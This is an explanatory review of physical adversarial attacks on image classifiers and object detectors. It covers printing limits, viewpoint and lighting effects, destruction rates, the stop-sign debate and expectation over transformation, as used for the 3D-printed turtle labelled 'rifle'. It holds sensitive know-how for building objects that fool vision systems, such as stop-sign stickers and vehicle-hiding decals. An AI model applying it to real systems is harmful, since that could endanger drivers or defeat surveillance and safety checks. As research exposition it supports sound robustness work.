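# Physical-world adversarial attacks: how much of an attacker's power survives viewpoint, light and printing

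## What a physical attack is and what lies between an object and a classifier's input

A physical adversarial attack causes a computer-vision model to make a mistake by changing something in front of the camera, such as by putting stickers on a stop sign, wearing eyeglass frames with a printed pattern, or shining a beam of coloured light. Physical attacks developed from earlier ones in which researchers edited the image file itself, and most of the vocabulary comes from that earlier work.

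An image classifier takes a picture as an array of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue, often from 0 to 255), and returns a label from a fixed list. Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are neural networks. Training on labelled photographs sets a network's weights, the internal values it uses to turn pixel numbers into a probability for each label. The network then returns the label with the highest probability.

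An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, shows a photograph of a robin that a network called VGG-19 labels correctly with 98.23% confidence. Shifting each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255, a change people cannot see, makes the network put the picture in a different class. That limit of 4 is the perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), which is the most the attacker may change the original. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), the first work to put printed adversarial pictures in front of a camera, used budgets of up to 16, on the grounds that people take a change of that size for slight noise if they notice it at all.

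An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, such as "yield" for a stop sign. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, such as "Speed Limit 45" for the same sign, which makes it harder.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to work out whether raising or lowering each pixel number makes the correct label less probable. The simplest method, called "fast", moves every number by ε in the damaging direction in a single step; iterative methods take many small steps and recalculate after each. A black-box attacker has no weights and often relies on transfer, building the altered picture against another model and then using it on the target. In a small demonstration, Kurakin and colleagues printed a photograph of a washing machine and several altered copies, then pointed a phone at the prints. The phone ran a different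 classifier from the one they had used to make the alterations. It labelled the clean print "washer" and mislabelled altered ones.

### From object to pixels

A digital attacker sets the pixel values that the classifier receives. That access is hard to get outside a laboratory (*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, 2026). A physical attacker can alter only objects, light or the lens, and a camera then produces the pixels.

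Fabrication is the first step that alters an attack, because a printer can reproduce only some of the colours a screen can show. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of decals meant to hide vehicles from drones, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared the result with the intended colours. Average chroma, a measure of how vivid a colour is, fell from 60.1 to 32.7, a loss of about 46%. Attackers who use light instead of ink also have a limited range of colours. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026), the experimenters first recorded how their transparent plastic sheets looked to the target camera, then started the search for an attack from those colours instead of from arbitrary red, green and blue values.

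Light then changes the colours again, and angle and distance change the shape and size of the pattern. To make a 3D-printed object that would keep fooling a classifier as people moved it about, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, planned for brightness from half to double the original, any rotation, and a printing error of up to 30% in each colour channel, with further shifts on top. Distance, unlike brightness, also destroys detail, so any part of the attack that depends on fine texture is lost before the image reaches the model. Shrestha and colleagues designed a decal two metres across as a grid of 256 by 256 cells. At the altitude they assumed, one image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, so the decal is only about 36 pixels wide in the image, and roughly seven cells in each direction blur into one pixel.

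The background also changes when the camera moves, and the sensor adds noise. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds with three cameras. On average, 78.26% of the pixels differed from one photograph to the next. They also compared digital patches (visible patterns confined to a small area) with prints of the same patches from an industrial machine that costs about $35,000, and 99.34% of the pixels differed. Both percentages need careful interpretation, because they count a pixel that changed by a single step the same as one that changed a lot, and models routinely cope with ordinary camera noise.

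Biton and colleagues also measured the effect of the attack itself on object detectors, models that locate things in a scene as well as naming them. With no patch, two detectors had an average confidence of 0.97 in five target objects. Patches pasted in digitally lowered it to 0.66, but the same patches, printed and stuck on, lowered it only to 0.90. The researchers used two ready-made attacks at default settings, so the figures describe what a fairly unambitious attacker loses when a patch is printed and photographed instead of pasted in digitally.

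Cropping and resizing are the last step before the classifier. A classifier expects a picture of fixed size with the object more or less filling it, so software has to find the object, cut it out and rescale it. Kurakin and colleagues put QR codes in the corners of each printed sheet so that a program could straighten the photograph and cut out every picture exactly. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put stickers on stop signs and cropped their photographs by hand in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. When they switched to partly random crops that still held most of the sign, the targeted success of one sticker design fell from 100% to an average of 70% on one road-sign classifier and from 80% to 60% on another. Untargeted success, which counts any wrong label, was 90% and 100% under the same crops. The less exact crops reduced the attacker's control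 over which wrong label appeared far more than they restored the right one.

Eykholt and colleagues identified four difficulties for a physical attacker. The first is environmental conditions, chiefly the changing distance and angle as a car approaches a sign, but also light, weather and dirt on the sign or the camera. The second is spatial constraints, because digital attacks change the whole picture, including the background, while a person with stickers can alter only the sign. The third is the physical limit on imperceptibility, since a change too faint for the sensor to register has no effect. The fourth is fabrication error, which covers both colours that a printer cannot make and mistakes in the ones that it can.

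Their method addresses each of these problems. They optimised over photographs of real signs taken at various distances and angles, and added artificial changes in brightness and position. A mask kept the changes on the sign, and they shaped it so that the changes, though visible, would look like graffiti, which people are used to ignoring. For the printer they borrowed a penalty, the non-printability score, that Sharif and colleagues had devised for eyeglass frames. It multiplies together each pattern colour's distances from all the printable colours, then adds up the products. A colour that the printer can reproduce exactly has a distance of zero from one of the printable colours, so its product is zero and adds nothing to the penalty.

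Giving up on invisibility changes what an attacker's budget limits. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) observes that digital attacks usually keep within a numerical cap on the change, whereas physical ones tend to be more conspicuous because they have to survive changes in light, pose and distance. Kurakin and colleagues could change every pixel a little, while Sharif and colleagues could change only the pixels on the glasses, but by any amount.

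### The two attackers' problems

Let *f* be the classifier, *x* the original picture and *y* the wrong label the attacker wants. Let *t* be one complete set of viewing conditions (angle, distance, lighting, background and amount of camera noise), so that *t*(*z*) is the pixel array a camera produces when it photographs the object *z* under those conditions.

| | Digital attacker | Physical attacker |
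|---|---|---|
| Picks | a pixel array *x′* | an object *z*, once |
| Within the limit that | *x′* differs from *x* by no more than ε | somebody can make *z* and put it in place |
| So that | *f*(*x′*) = *y* | *f*(*t*(*z*)) = *y* for most conditions *t* |

How many conditions count as "most" depends on the use. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to classify every tenth frame or so and take a majority vote, so the attacker would need to fool the classifier in more than half of the sampled frames. An intruder who gets five tries at a face-recognition door needs only one to work. Athalye and colleagues avoid setting a threshold by reporting adversariality, the proportion of views of an object that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

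A physical attack limits the attacker in two largely independent ways. First, no object can make a camera produce certain pixel arrays, because they require colours that ink cannot produce, detail that the lens blurs, or changes to a background that the attacker cannot touch. Second, the same object has to work repeatedly, and the attacker cannot re-edit it between photographs.

Either can occur alone. In a passport booth with a fixed lamp, a fixed camera and a chin rest, an attacker wearing printed glasses is still limited to printable colours but hardly has to worry about viewpoint. A digital attacker who uploads an image file to a service that randomly crops and rescales it before classification can use any colour, but the same file has to work across many crops and scales.

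Athalye and colleagues found that an object generally has to be changed more to fool a classifier under a wider range of conditions. Surviving rotation of up to 30 degrees, for example, takes a smaller change than surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling together. In the extreme case they give, the conditions replace every pixel with a random value, and no adversarial example can exist.

Shrestha and colleagues give a rare count of how many values a physical attacker can adjust. Their decal starts as 196,608 numbers (256 by 256 cells, three colours each). After they limited its detail and colours and required it to stay near a plausible reference design, 1,386 adjustable values remained. Restricting the colours did not always weaken the attack. When they ran the same optimisation with an idealised set of colours and with the duller set their printer could produce, the duller set did better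 on three of six segmentation models (models that label an image pixel by pixel) and worse on several other targets. The number of options left to an attacker is therefore not a reliable guide to how well the attack will work.

### How many objects would work, and whether a search finds one

The fooling set consists of all objects that satisfy the right-hand column of the table. Its size does not determine how likely an attacker with a given method and amount of computing is to find a member of it, because a search can quickly find a member of a tiny set or miss a huge set entirely.

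Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made this distinction precise for digital attacks. A model's true adversarial risk is its average loss when each input is replaced by the worst one within the budget. Nobody can compute that for a realistic network, so experimenters run a particular attack and report the loss it achieves, which cannot exceed the true risk. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the two the model's obscurity to that attack. To show that the gap can be large, they attacked published defences with a different search, which tries small random changes and tracks which way the score moves, and so needs no gradient from the network. A defence called PixelDefend had kept 75% accuracy on small pictures under attack, but fell below 10% against the new search. Another fell from 75% to zero. The models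 and the budget had not changed, so the same pictures could fool them as before, and the new search was better at finding them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that most papers proposing defences are soon shown to be wrong, and attributed much of this to the difficulty of evaluation.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates how many independent directions are spanned by the pictures a network assigns to a given class. Salvatore and colleagues collected such pictures by repeatedly starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network assigned it to the class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary network on pictures of 3,072 numbers each, the estimate was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of one class. By this estimate,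 the pictures a network classifies as "cat" extend in nearly every direction in the space of possible pictures, and some of them lie close to any starting picture. This is a strong reason to expect digital attacks to keep working, but only a weak one for physical attacks, because most of the generated pictures look like static and the estimate doesn't measure which of them a camera pointed at a real object could record.

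Physical experiments measure whether a particular method finds an object that fools the classifier. A researcher uses one method to make one or a few objects, photographs them and counts the successes. An object that works shows that the fooling set has at least one member. Kurakin and colleagues made no effort to help their pictures survive printing, and they called their results a lower bound on what a more specialised attack could achieve. The same caution applies to the destruction rate, the share of working adversarial images that stop working after a change such as printing and photographing, because it describes only the images that one method produced.

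A failed physical test proves less than a successful one. Shrestha and colleagues printed scaled-down decals, photographed them on model vehicles and recorded no successes. But their sample was so small that the true success rate could have been as high as 13.3%, and their simulation had predicted 12.1%. The attack may therefore fail in the real world or work about as well as the simulation predicted, and the test could not rule out better decals that the search never reached.

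There are three views on how much all this protects classifiers. The first is that ordinary changes in viewpoint and light break adversarial examples so easily that systems with moving cameras face little danger in practice. The second is that attackers can account for those changes when they optimise an object, mainly with expectation over transformation (EOT), which maximises the object's average success over a chosen range of conditions. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes EOT as the standard way to make physical attacks. The third view is that an object may fool a classifier on frame after frame without making the product that uses the classifier do anything wrong. This is close to the conclusion of *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) that the thing to study is the whole pipeline, not the isolated model.

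## The view that changing viewpoint and light destroys adversarial examples

In 2016 and 2017, there were good reasons to think that a moving camera would protect a classifier even without a deliberate defence. An attacker tunes an adversarial example to one array of pixels, and a camera hardly ever records the same array twice. If the attack depends on exact pixel values, ordinary changes in framing, distance and light should break it.

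### Moving the picture undoes the change

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) made an early version of this argument in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. They altered photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 classes, until three well-known networks got them wrong. They then cropped each altered picture to the object and ran the network again. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the correct label was among the network's five most probable answers. AlexNet's top-5 accuracy was 78.4% on the original pictures, 0.5% on the altered ones, and 78.0% on the altered ones after cropping. Cropping brought the other two networks back up from about 1% to about 83%.

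Their explanation is that, near a picture of an object it recognises, a network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels, so its score for the right label splits into one part from the object and one from the attacker's change. Cropping and rescaling move both the object and the change. The object's part of the score stays nearly the same because the network was trained on objects at many sizes and positions. The attacker's change looks nothing like an object, so training didn't make the network's response to it similarly stable, and once moved it no longer lines up with the weights it was designed to exploit.

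An attacker could plan for the crop. When Luo and colleagues computed the adversarial change for the cropped picture itself, AlexNet's accuracy fell to 1.8%. Shifting the crop slightly, so that about 12% of it was background, brought accuracy back to 76.8%. They concluded that a defender can always pick a crop that the attacker did not plan for.

The design of the experiment partly explains the size of the recovery. Luo and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would fool the network, so each altered picture was only just misclassified, and any weakening of the change would restore the right answer. When they gave every picture a change of the same, barely visible size, cropping recovered 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy. The attacker in these tests also planned for only one framing at a time.

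### Printing, photographing and the destruction rate

Luo and colleagues did all of this in software, whereas Kurakin and colleagues tested printed images. They altered ImageNet pictures to fool the Inception v3 classifier, printed clean and altered copies side by side on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, and photographed the sheets with a hand-held phone. They used normal indoor lighting and pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, but deliberately did not control angle, distance or light any more closely. They discarded any photograph in which the cropping program could not find all four QR codes on the sheet, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the pictures.

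"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compared the one-step "fast" attack with two iterative ones. The "basic iterative" attack changes each pixel value by 1 at a time, for 20 steps at a budget of 16. The "least likely class" attack takes the same small steps towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability for the clean picture, such as "aeroplane" for a dog. On a computer, this last attack was by far the strongest. At a budget of 16, it cut accuracy on randomly chosen pictures to 1.0%, compared with 36.3% for the fast attack.

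Kurakin and colleagues used 102 pictures in each condition. In their average case, they picked the pictures at random. In the prefiltered case, they kept only pictures that the network labelled correctly when clean but mislabelled with at least 80% confidence when altered. This represents an attacker who checks on a computer that an attack works before printing it.

To measure what the camera did, they introduced the destruction rate:

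*d* = (pictures labelled correctly when clean, wrongly when altered, and correctly again after the transformation) ÷ (pictures labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when altered)

In the prefiltered case, every attack worked before photographing, so the share destroyed is the share of pictures the classifier labelled correctly afterwards. For the fast attack at a budget of 16, the published percentages fit 5 correct labels out of 99 usable pictures, or 5.1%. For the least likely class attack, they fit 84 out of 96, or 87.5%.

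The next table gives the prefiltered results for the largest and smallest budgets. The last three columns come from the same photographs and show how often the classifier was wrong.

| Attack | Budget | Destruction rate | Altered pictures wrong in photo | Clean pictures wrong in photo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 5.1% | 94.9% | 18.2% | 76.7 points |
| Fast | 2 | 49.5% | 50.5% | 11.1% | 39.4 points |
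| Basic iterative | 16 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 6.7% | 33.3 points |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 80.8% | 19.2% | 6.1% | 13.1 points |
| Least likely class | 16 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 4.2% | 8.3 points |
| Least likely class | 2 | 93.1% | 6.9% | 7.8% | −0.9 points |

The ranking of the attacks on printed images is the reverse of their ranking on a computer. Kurakin and colleagues attributed this to the iterative attacks making finer changes. The fast attack changes every value as far as the budget allows, which leaves a coarse, strong pattern. The iterative attacks adjust each value based on all the others, often without using the whole budget, and the result depends on exact relations between neighbouring pixels. Printing, refocusing and resampling destroy those relations by averaging neighbouring pixels together.

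The prefiltered pictures fooled the network with at least 80% confidence, but with the iterative attacks they held up worse than random ones, the opposite of what one would expect. At a budget of 16, the basic iterative attack had a destruction rate of 60.0% for prefiltered pictures and 40.4% in the average case. For the least likely class attack, the rates were 87.5% and 72.2%. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through subtle adjustments that a camera wipes out.

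The column for clean pictures matters because printing and photographing can cause errors even without an attack. In the fast-attack run at a budget of 16, accuracy on the unaltered pictures fell from 100% to 81.8% after they were printed and photographed. The destruction rate doesn't account for this. It counts an attack as surviving whenever the photograph gets a wrong label, even if the clean print got one as well. At a budget of 2, the least likely class attack survived by this measure in 6.9% of cases, but accuracy was slightly worse on the clean prints, so there is no sign that the attack still had any effect.

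The baseline error rate on clean prints also varies between attacks, from about 4% to nearly 23% across all the prefiltered runs, and it is higher for the fast attack at every budget. This is probably because of the filter. The fast attack takes a single crude step and produces a confident error only on some pictures, which may well be ones the network was already less sure of. The fast attack's 5.1% accuracy figure therefore probably makes it look slightly stronger than it is, but the 76.7-point gap from clean prints is far too large for this effect to explain.

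Both sides of the later argument could use these tables. Kurakin and colleagues stressed that, in the average case, the fast attack at a budget of 16 left about two thirds of photographed pictures with a wrong top label, and took this as proof that adversarial examples exist in the physical world. Photographing hardly changed the accuracy on those altered pictures, which was 36.3% before and 36.4% after. A sceptic could reply that the attacks with the strongest digital results lost most of their effect when printed and photographed. The least likely class attack lowered the classifier's accuracy by 78 points on a computer but by only 11 in photographs (60.0% on altered prints against 71.1% on clean ones).

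The experiment was poor evidence about moving cameras for either side, though, because the phone pointed straight at the page and the program used the QR codes to undo most of the effect of angle and distance before the image reached the classifier.

### Blur, noise, compression and brightness

To find out which part of the process undid the attacks, Kurakin and colleagues applied simple transformations one at a time, in software, to 1,000 pictures altered with a budget of 16. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20% of the least likely class attacks. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid many more, up to 80% or 90% of the iterative attacks, but no transformation undid every attack.

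This counts against the part of the view that concerns light. A change in brightness scales or shifts all the pixel values together and leaves the pattern in place, so the attack mostly survives. Removing or scrambling fine detail does destroy the attack, and ordinary equipment does this by default. The scanner in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016), for instance, blurred images by about one pixel in one direction and half a pixel in the other.

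JPEG compression makes files smaller by storing fine detail less precisely, and several groups hoped to use it as a defence. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) found that recompressing a picture often reversed much of the damage from small changes made by the fast attack, but was not enough for larger ones. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposed compressing images systematically and combining several compressed versions. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported that the newer JPEG2000 worked better than JPEG against both the fast and the basic iterative attack, especially at high compression.

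By then the limits of compression as a defense were fairly clear. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that heavy compression makes a classifier worse on ordinary pictures, while light compression often leaves the attack in place. It also cites work by Shin and Song showing that adversarial examples can survive JPEG compression. As with Luo and colleagues' crops, the good results came against attackers who had not planned for the defense.

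### Stop signs at two distances

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) stated the view most boldly, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They pointed out that earlier physical tests used a single photograph taken from close by, whereas a car sees a stop sign repeatedly as it approaches. If an altered sign fools the system only from a narrow range of distances, the system will read the sign correctly in most frames, and a majority vote over recent frames will give the car the correct answer.

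They photographed stop signs from a car window and altered the pictures to fool two models: YOLO, a widely used object detector, and a road-sign classifier they had trained. They used the fast attack, an iterative attack and L-BFGS, an older optimisation method that looks for a small change. For the fast and iterative attacks they set the budget at 51 out of 255, more than three times the largest in Kurakin and colleagues' printed pictures, so that a failure could not be blamed on the changes being too small. They cropped the signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the printed signs were so small, these distances correspond to viewing a real sign from several metres away. They then counted how often YOLO detected a stop sign.

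At half a metre, the iterative attack worked fairly well. YOLO detected 65% of the clean prints and 29% of the altered ones. At 1.5 metres it detected 28% of the clean prints and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. The destruction rate rose from 32% to 86% for the iterative attack and from 51% to 93% for L-BFGS.

They also attached printed signs, some clean and some altered, to a real stop sign one at a time and drove towards it several times. YOLO processed two frames a second from a camera on the windscreen. The altered signs behaved much like the clean ones. YOLO mistook one of them for a sports ball in two frames and got the rest right, and Lu and colleagues attributed the two errors to low resolution and the detector's ordinary mistakes. In the laboratory, with the camera about 20 centimetres from an altered sign, YOLO consistently reported a toilet from one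 angle but not from others.

The results are weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed 72% of the clean prints, so an attack meant to make it miss signs had few detections left to remove. The test can't show whether distance weakened the attack or only the detector. Fast-attack patterns built against the road-sign classifier even had more effect from further off, cutting YOLO's detections from 67% to 47% at half a metre but from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. With 30 pictures, that last drop is from nine signs to two. Lu and colleagues attributed the stronger effect to these patterns happening to be coarser, and accepted that an attack may work best at a distance other than the nearest. They also tested every print on YOLO, including those built to fool the classifier, so half of the experiment measured whether an attack carries over to a different model as well as whether it survives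 distance.

They acknowledged another weakness. Their attack on YOLO tried to reduce the detector's entire output, including box coordinates, so much of the optimization went toward outputs unrelated to stop signs. Each altered picture was also optimized on a single digital image, with no requirement that the sign work from more than one distance.

Lu and colleagues ended by asking whether anyone could construct examples that are adversarial for many or most viewing conditions. If so, they expected such examples to reveal a good deal about how networks represent patterns. If not, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

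### What the later work refuted

Athalye (2017) replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on the website of the AI company OpenAI. He agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. A classifier mistook his adversarial picture of a cat for a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat". He then optimised a picture over many random zooms, rotations and shifts at once, the approach that became EOT, and it kept fooling the classifier across all of them.

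In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) narrowed their position in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Instead of relying on changes of view in general, they claimed that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fools a detector, as opposed to a classifier working on cropped pictures. To support this, they ran two detectors on the sticker-covered signs of Eykholt and colleagues.

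Lu and colleagues also explained why it would be strange for a sign to fool a network from everywhere. Networks do well on ordinary photographs, so photographs that fool them must be rare. As a car approaches a sign, the view varies in two angles and in distance, and the network would have to be wrong at every point of that three-dimensional range. This could happen if training on many views of each object teaches a network to respond the same way to any pattern seen from different sides, including a misleading one. They thought that this explanation needed strong evidence, and preferred the simpler one that close cropping had removed most of the change of view from the earlier tests.

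Two months later, three of the same four researchers published a counterexample. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and searched for patterns that would each lower a detector's average stop-sign score across frames from many of the videos. When they pasted the patterns digitally into new videos, the patterns worked nearly every time. They then printed three and drove past them, and only the one with the most extreme changes clearly worked. The detector, Faster R-CNN, found that sign in 37% of frames and an ordinary stop sign nearby in 74%. For the two milder patterns, it found the altered and ordinary signs at similar rates (65% against 58%, and 43% against 48%). *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) described posters and stickers that make a detector ignore a stop sign in scenes with varying distance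 and perspective.

The general claim, that no object can stay adversarial over a wide range of views and that a moving camera is therefore enough protection, was false. The experiments of 2015 to 2017 had tested only a narrower claim, that attacks built for one exact picture stop working when the picture changes. That claim still holds, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced the result before working on a way around it.

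Another part of the view survived in a weaker form, since an attack usually needs a bigger change to work across many views. Lu, Sibai and Fabry tested this by halving the resolution of their images and then restoring it, which removes fine detail. For attacks built on a single image, the detector went from finding none of 10 signs to finding all 10. For one of the patterns built over many views, it went from 1 frame in 110 to 8. They guessed that tiny changes work by adding up many small numerical effects, which is easily upset, while large ones work because the network recognises them as a pattern, much as it recognises an object. They did not test this, but it would explain the puzzle they raised in October, since a network that has learned to recognise patterns from many sides would also misidentify some of them from many sides.

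How much larger the change must be depends on the range of views it has to survive. Athalye's cat that withstood zooming looked unaltered to most people, but Lu and colleagues noted that the version that also withstood rotation had obvious marks. Attacks on detectors have needed large changes more consistently. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of a decade of such work, still gave as a general rule that physical attacks on detectors need large changes for the camera to pick them up.

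## The view that attackers can optimise for viewpoint and light: 3D-printed objects

Athalye and colleagues attributed the earlier failures to tuning each attack to a single picture, not to adversarial examples in general. They addressed this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which they used to 3D-print a turtle that a classifier usually labelled "rifle".

### Averaging over views

An ordinary targeted attack starts from a picture *x* and searches for an altered picture *x′* that solves this problem:

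maximise log *P*(*y* | *x′*), keeping ‖*x′* − *x*‖ < ε

Here *P*(*y* | *x′*) is the probability the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label *y*, and ε is the perturbation budget. The classifier receives *x′* exactly as the attacker left it.

EOT puts the camera inside the problem. The attacker chooses a distribution *T* of transformations, and *t* is one random draw from it, such as "rotate by 12 degrees, darken slightly, add some noise". The classifier now receives *t*(*x′*), and the attacker maximises the average (written E) over many draws:

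maximise E[log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x′*))], with *t* drawn from *T*

A picture that works in only one framing scores badly, because nearly every draw moves it out of that framing.

The logarithm heavily penalises views where the attack fails outright, which pushes the search to improve those views instead of perfecting the ones that already work. Suppose one design gives the attacker's label a probability of 99% from the front and 1% from the side, while another gives it 40% from both. The first has the higher average probability (50% against 40%), but the second has the higher average logarithm (about −0.9 against −2.3). The second may well succeed from both views, because a probability of 40% will often be the highest among 1,000 labels. Adversariality, the share of views that get the attacker's label, would be a poor objective for a gradient-based search, because each view either gets the label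 or doesn't, and a tiny change of colour usually leaves the share unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues also change the budget, limiting the average difference between the pictures that the classifier receives, δ = E[*d*(*t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*))], where *d* is a measure of distance between two pictures. When *x* is the colouring of a 3D object, the attacker edits a flat sheet that is wrapped round the object's shape. A change on the sheet may look large or small, or be invisible, depending on where it ends up. Measuring the difference on the finished views accounts for this.

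Enforcing a strict limit on δ would take an awkward calculation at every step, so they subtracted the distance from the score instead:

maximise E[log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x′*)) − λ ‖LAB(*t*(*x′*)) − LAB(*t*(*x*))‖]

LAB codes colours so that equal distances between them look like roughly equal differences to people. The constant λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying close to the original, at the expense of fooling the classifier. The attack no longer caps the size of the change, so Athalye and colleagues measured it afterwards.

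The program can't average over every possible view, so it estimates the average from a random sample. At each step, it draws a batch of transformations, works out how the score under each one would respond to every value in *x′*, averages the responses and moves *x′* a little in the direction that improves the score. It then clips any impossible colours and draws a new batch. Because the views keep changing, the search can't settle on a pattern that suits one particular set of them. Rendering a 3D object in a new pose takes a lot of computing, so for 3D objects the researchers used batches of 40 views and replaced at least eight at each step.

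### How a rendered object becomes a linear map

When the attacker transforms a flat picture, *t* is simple arithmetic on pixels, and its effect on the score is easy to trace back. For a 3D-printed turtle, *t* has to include a renderer, the software that draws a 3D model as it would look from a given position. The attacker edits the model's texture, the flat sheet of colours that covers its surface, and needs to know how each point on the sheet affects each pixel of the drawing, which ordinary renderers do not calculate.

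Athalye and colleagues found a way round this by fixing the pose, the light and everything else for one drawing. Each pixel in the drawing is then a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the whole drawing is

*t*(*x*) = *Mx* + *b*

Each row of the matrix *M* describes one pixel on the screen. If that pixel falls halfway between two texture pixels, its row has a weight of one half for each and zero for the rest. If it shows the background, its row is all zeros and *b* supplies the colour. Standard renderers already work out which point of the texture each screen pixel shows, so the researchers modified one to return those coordinates.

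The derivative of the rendered image *Mx* + *b* with respect to the texture *x* is *M*. Multiplying the classifier's gradient over the screen pixels by the transpose of *M* therefore gives the gradient over the texture. The map is linear only for a fixed pose, so the program has to recompute *M* and *b* for each new pose. Texture on the far side of the object has zero weight in *M*, so it receives no gradient from the classifier at that step.

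Rendering extended the method beyond flat signs. Eykholt and colleagues had optimised their stickers over real photographs of a sign. Athalye and colleagues thought this laborious, since each new attack needs a large set of photographs. The approach also has no obvious 3D equivalent, because turning an object such as a turtle hides some of its surface and exposes more. A renderer can generate as many views as computing time allows.

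### The ranges, and printing error as one more transformation

In EOT the attacker chooses *T*, and an object is not guaranteed to work outside it. The next table gives the ranges used in the three experiments. Colours run from 0 to 1. The program drew every value independently, and all except the noise itself uniformly.

| What varies | Flat pictures | Simulated 3D objects | Printed 3D objects |
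|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | up to 22.5° either way | any | any |
| Size or camera distance | 0.9 to 1.4 times the size | distance 2.5 to 3.0 | distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Position | anywhere in the frame | ±0.05 | ±0.05 |
| Plain background | not varied | near-black to white | near-black to white |
| Brightness, added | ±0.05 | not varied | ±0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | not varied | not varied | 0.5 to 2.0 |
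| Each colour channel, added | not varied | not varied | ±0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied | not varied | not varied | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Camera noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | not varied | 0 to 0.1 |

The two rows on colour channels model the printer's colour error. A list of printable colours, such as Sharif and colleagues used, helps if the printer makes the same errors every time. Athalye and colleagues found that colour accuracy varied from one 3D print to the next, so they could not draw up a fixed list. They treated the printer's error like the camera angle, as an unknown that the texture had to tolerate. Under their ranges, a red value of 0.5 could print as anything from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, before lighting changed it further.

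An attacker who prepares for errors that a particular printer never makes has to alter the object more. Athalye and colleagues predicted, but did not test, that a better printer or a finer model of the colours it can produce would have let them alter the object less.

### Results in simulation and in print

Athalye and colleagues had full access to the weights of the classifier they attacked, Inception v3, which Kurakin and colleagues also attacked. They picked every target label at random. Inception v3 labelled 78.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly.

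The flat test used the first 1,000 pictures of ImageNet's validation set, with one adversarial version of each checked under 1,000 random transformations. The 3D test used ten models from websites (a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi), with 20 textures for each model and a different target label for each texture. Each of the 200 results was checked from 100 random poses. The final test used 100 photographs each of a 3D-printed turtle, with "rifle" as the target, and a 3D-printed baseball, with "espresso" as the target.

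| Test | Unaltered, correct label | Altered, correct label | Altered, attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat pictures | 70.0% | 0.9% | 96.4% (standard deviation 4.4 points) |
| 200 simulated 3D objects | 68.8% | 1.1% | 83.4% (standard deviation 21.7 points) |
| Printed turtle | 100% | 2% | 82% |
| Printed baseball | 100% | 10% | 59% |

The remaining photographs, 16% for the turtle and 31% for the baseball, got another wrong label, often one close to the target. After "rifle", the most frequent labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the baseball was sometimes labelled "coffee" or "bakery". This fits the guess by Lu, Sibai and Fabry that large changes work because a network recognises them as a pattern, but it is only indirect evidence.

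The classifier mislabelled about 30% of simulated views of unaltered objects, so a wrong label alone would be weak evidence that the attack worked. But it gave these objects the attacker's chosen label in only 0.01% of views, so ordinary errors explain almost none of the 83.4%.

Most textures for the simulated objects worked from nearly every pose, but some worked from far fewer, which the average doesn't show. The 3D textures needed about a hundred times the average change per pixel that the flat pictures did, and still succeeded less often.

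### Two prints and one classifier

Lu and colleagues had ended by asking whether anyone could build an object that stays adversarial from most positions. The turtle and the baseball showed that this was possible against an image classifier. The small sample doesn't weaken that conclusion, because one example is enough to show that such an object can exist.

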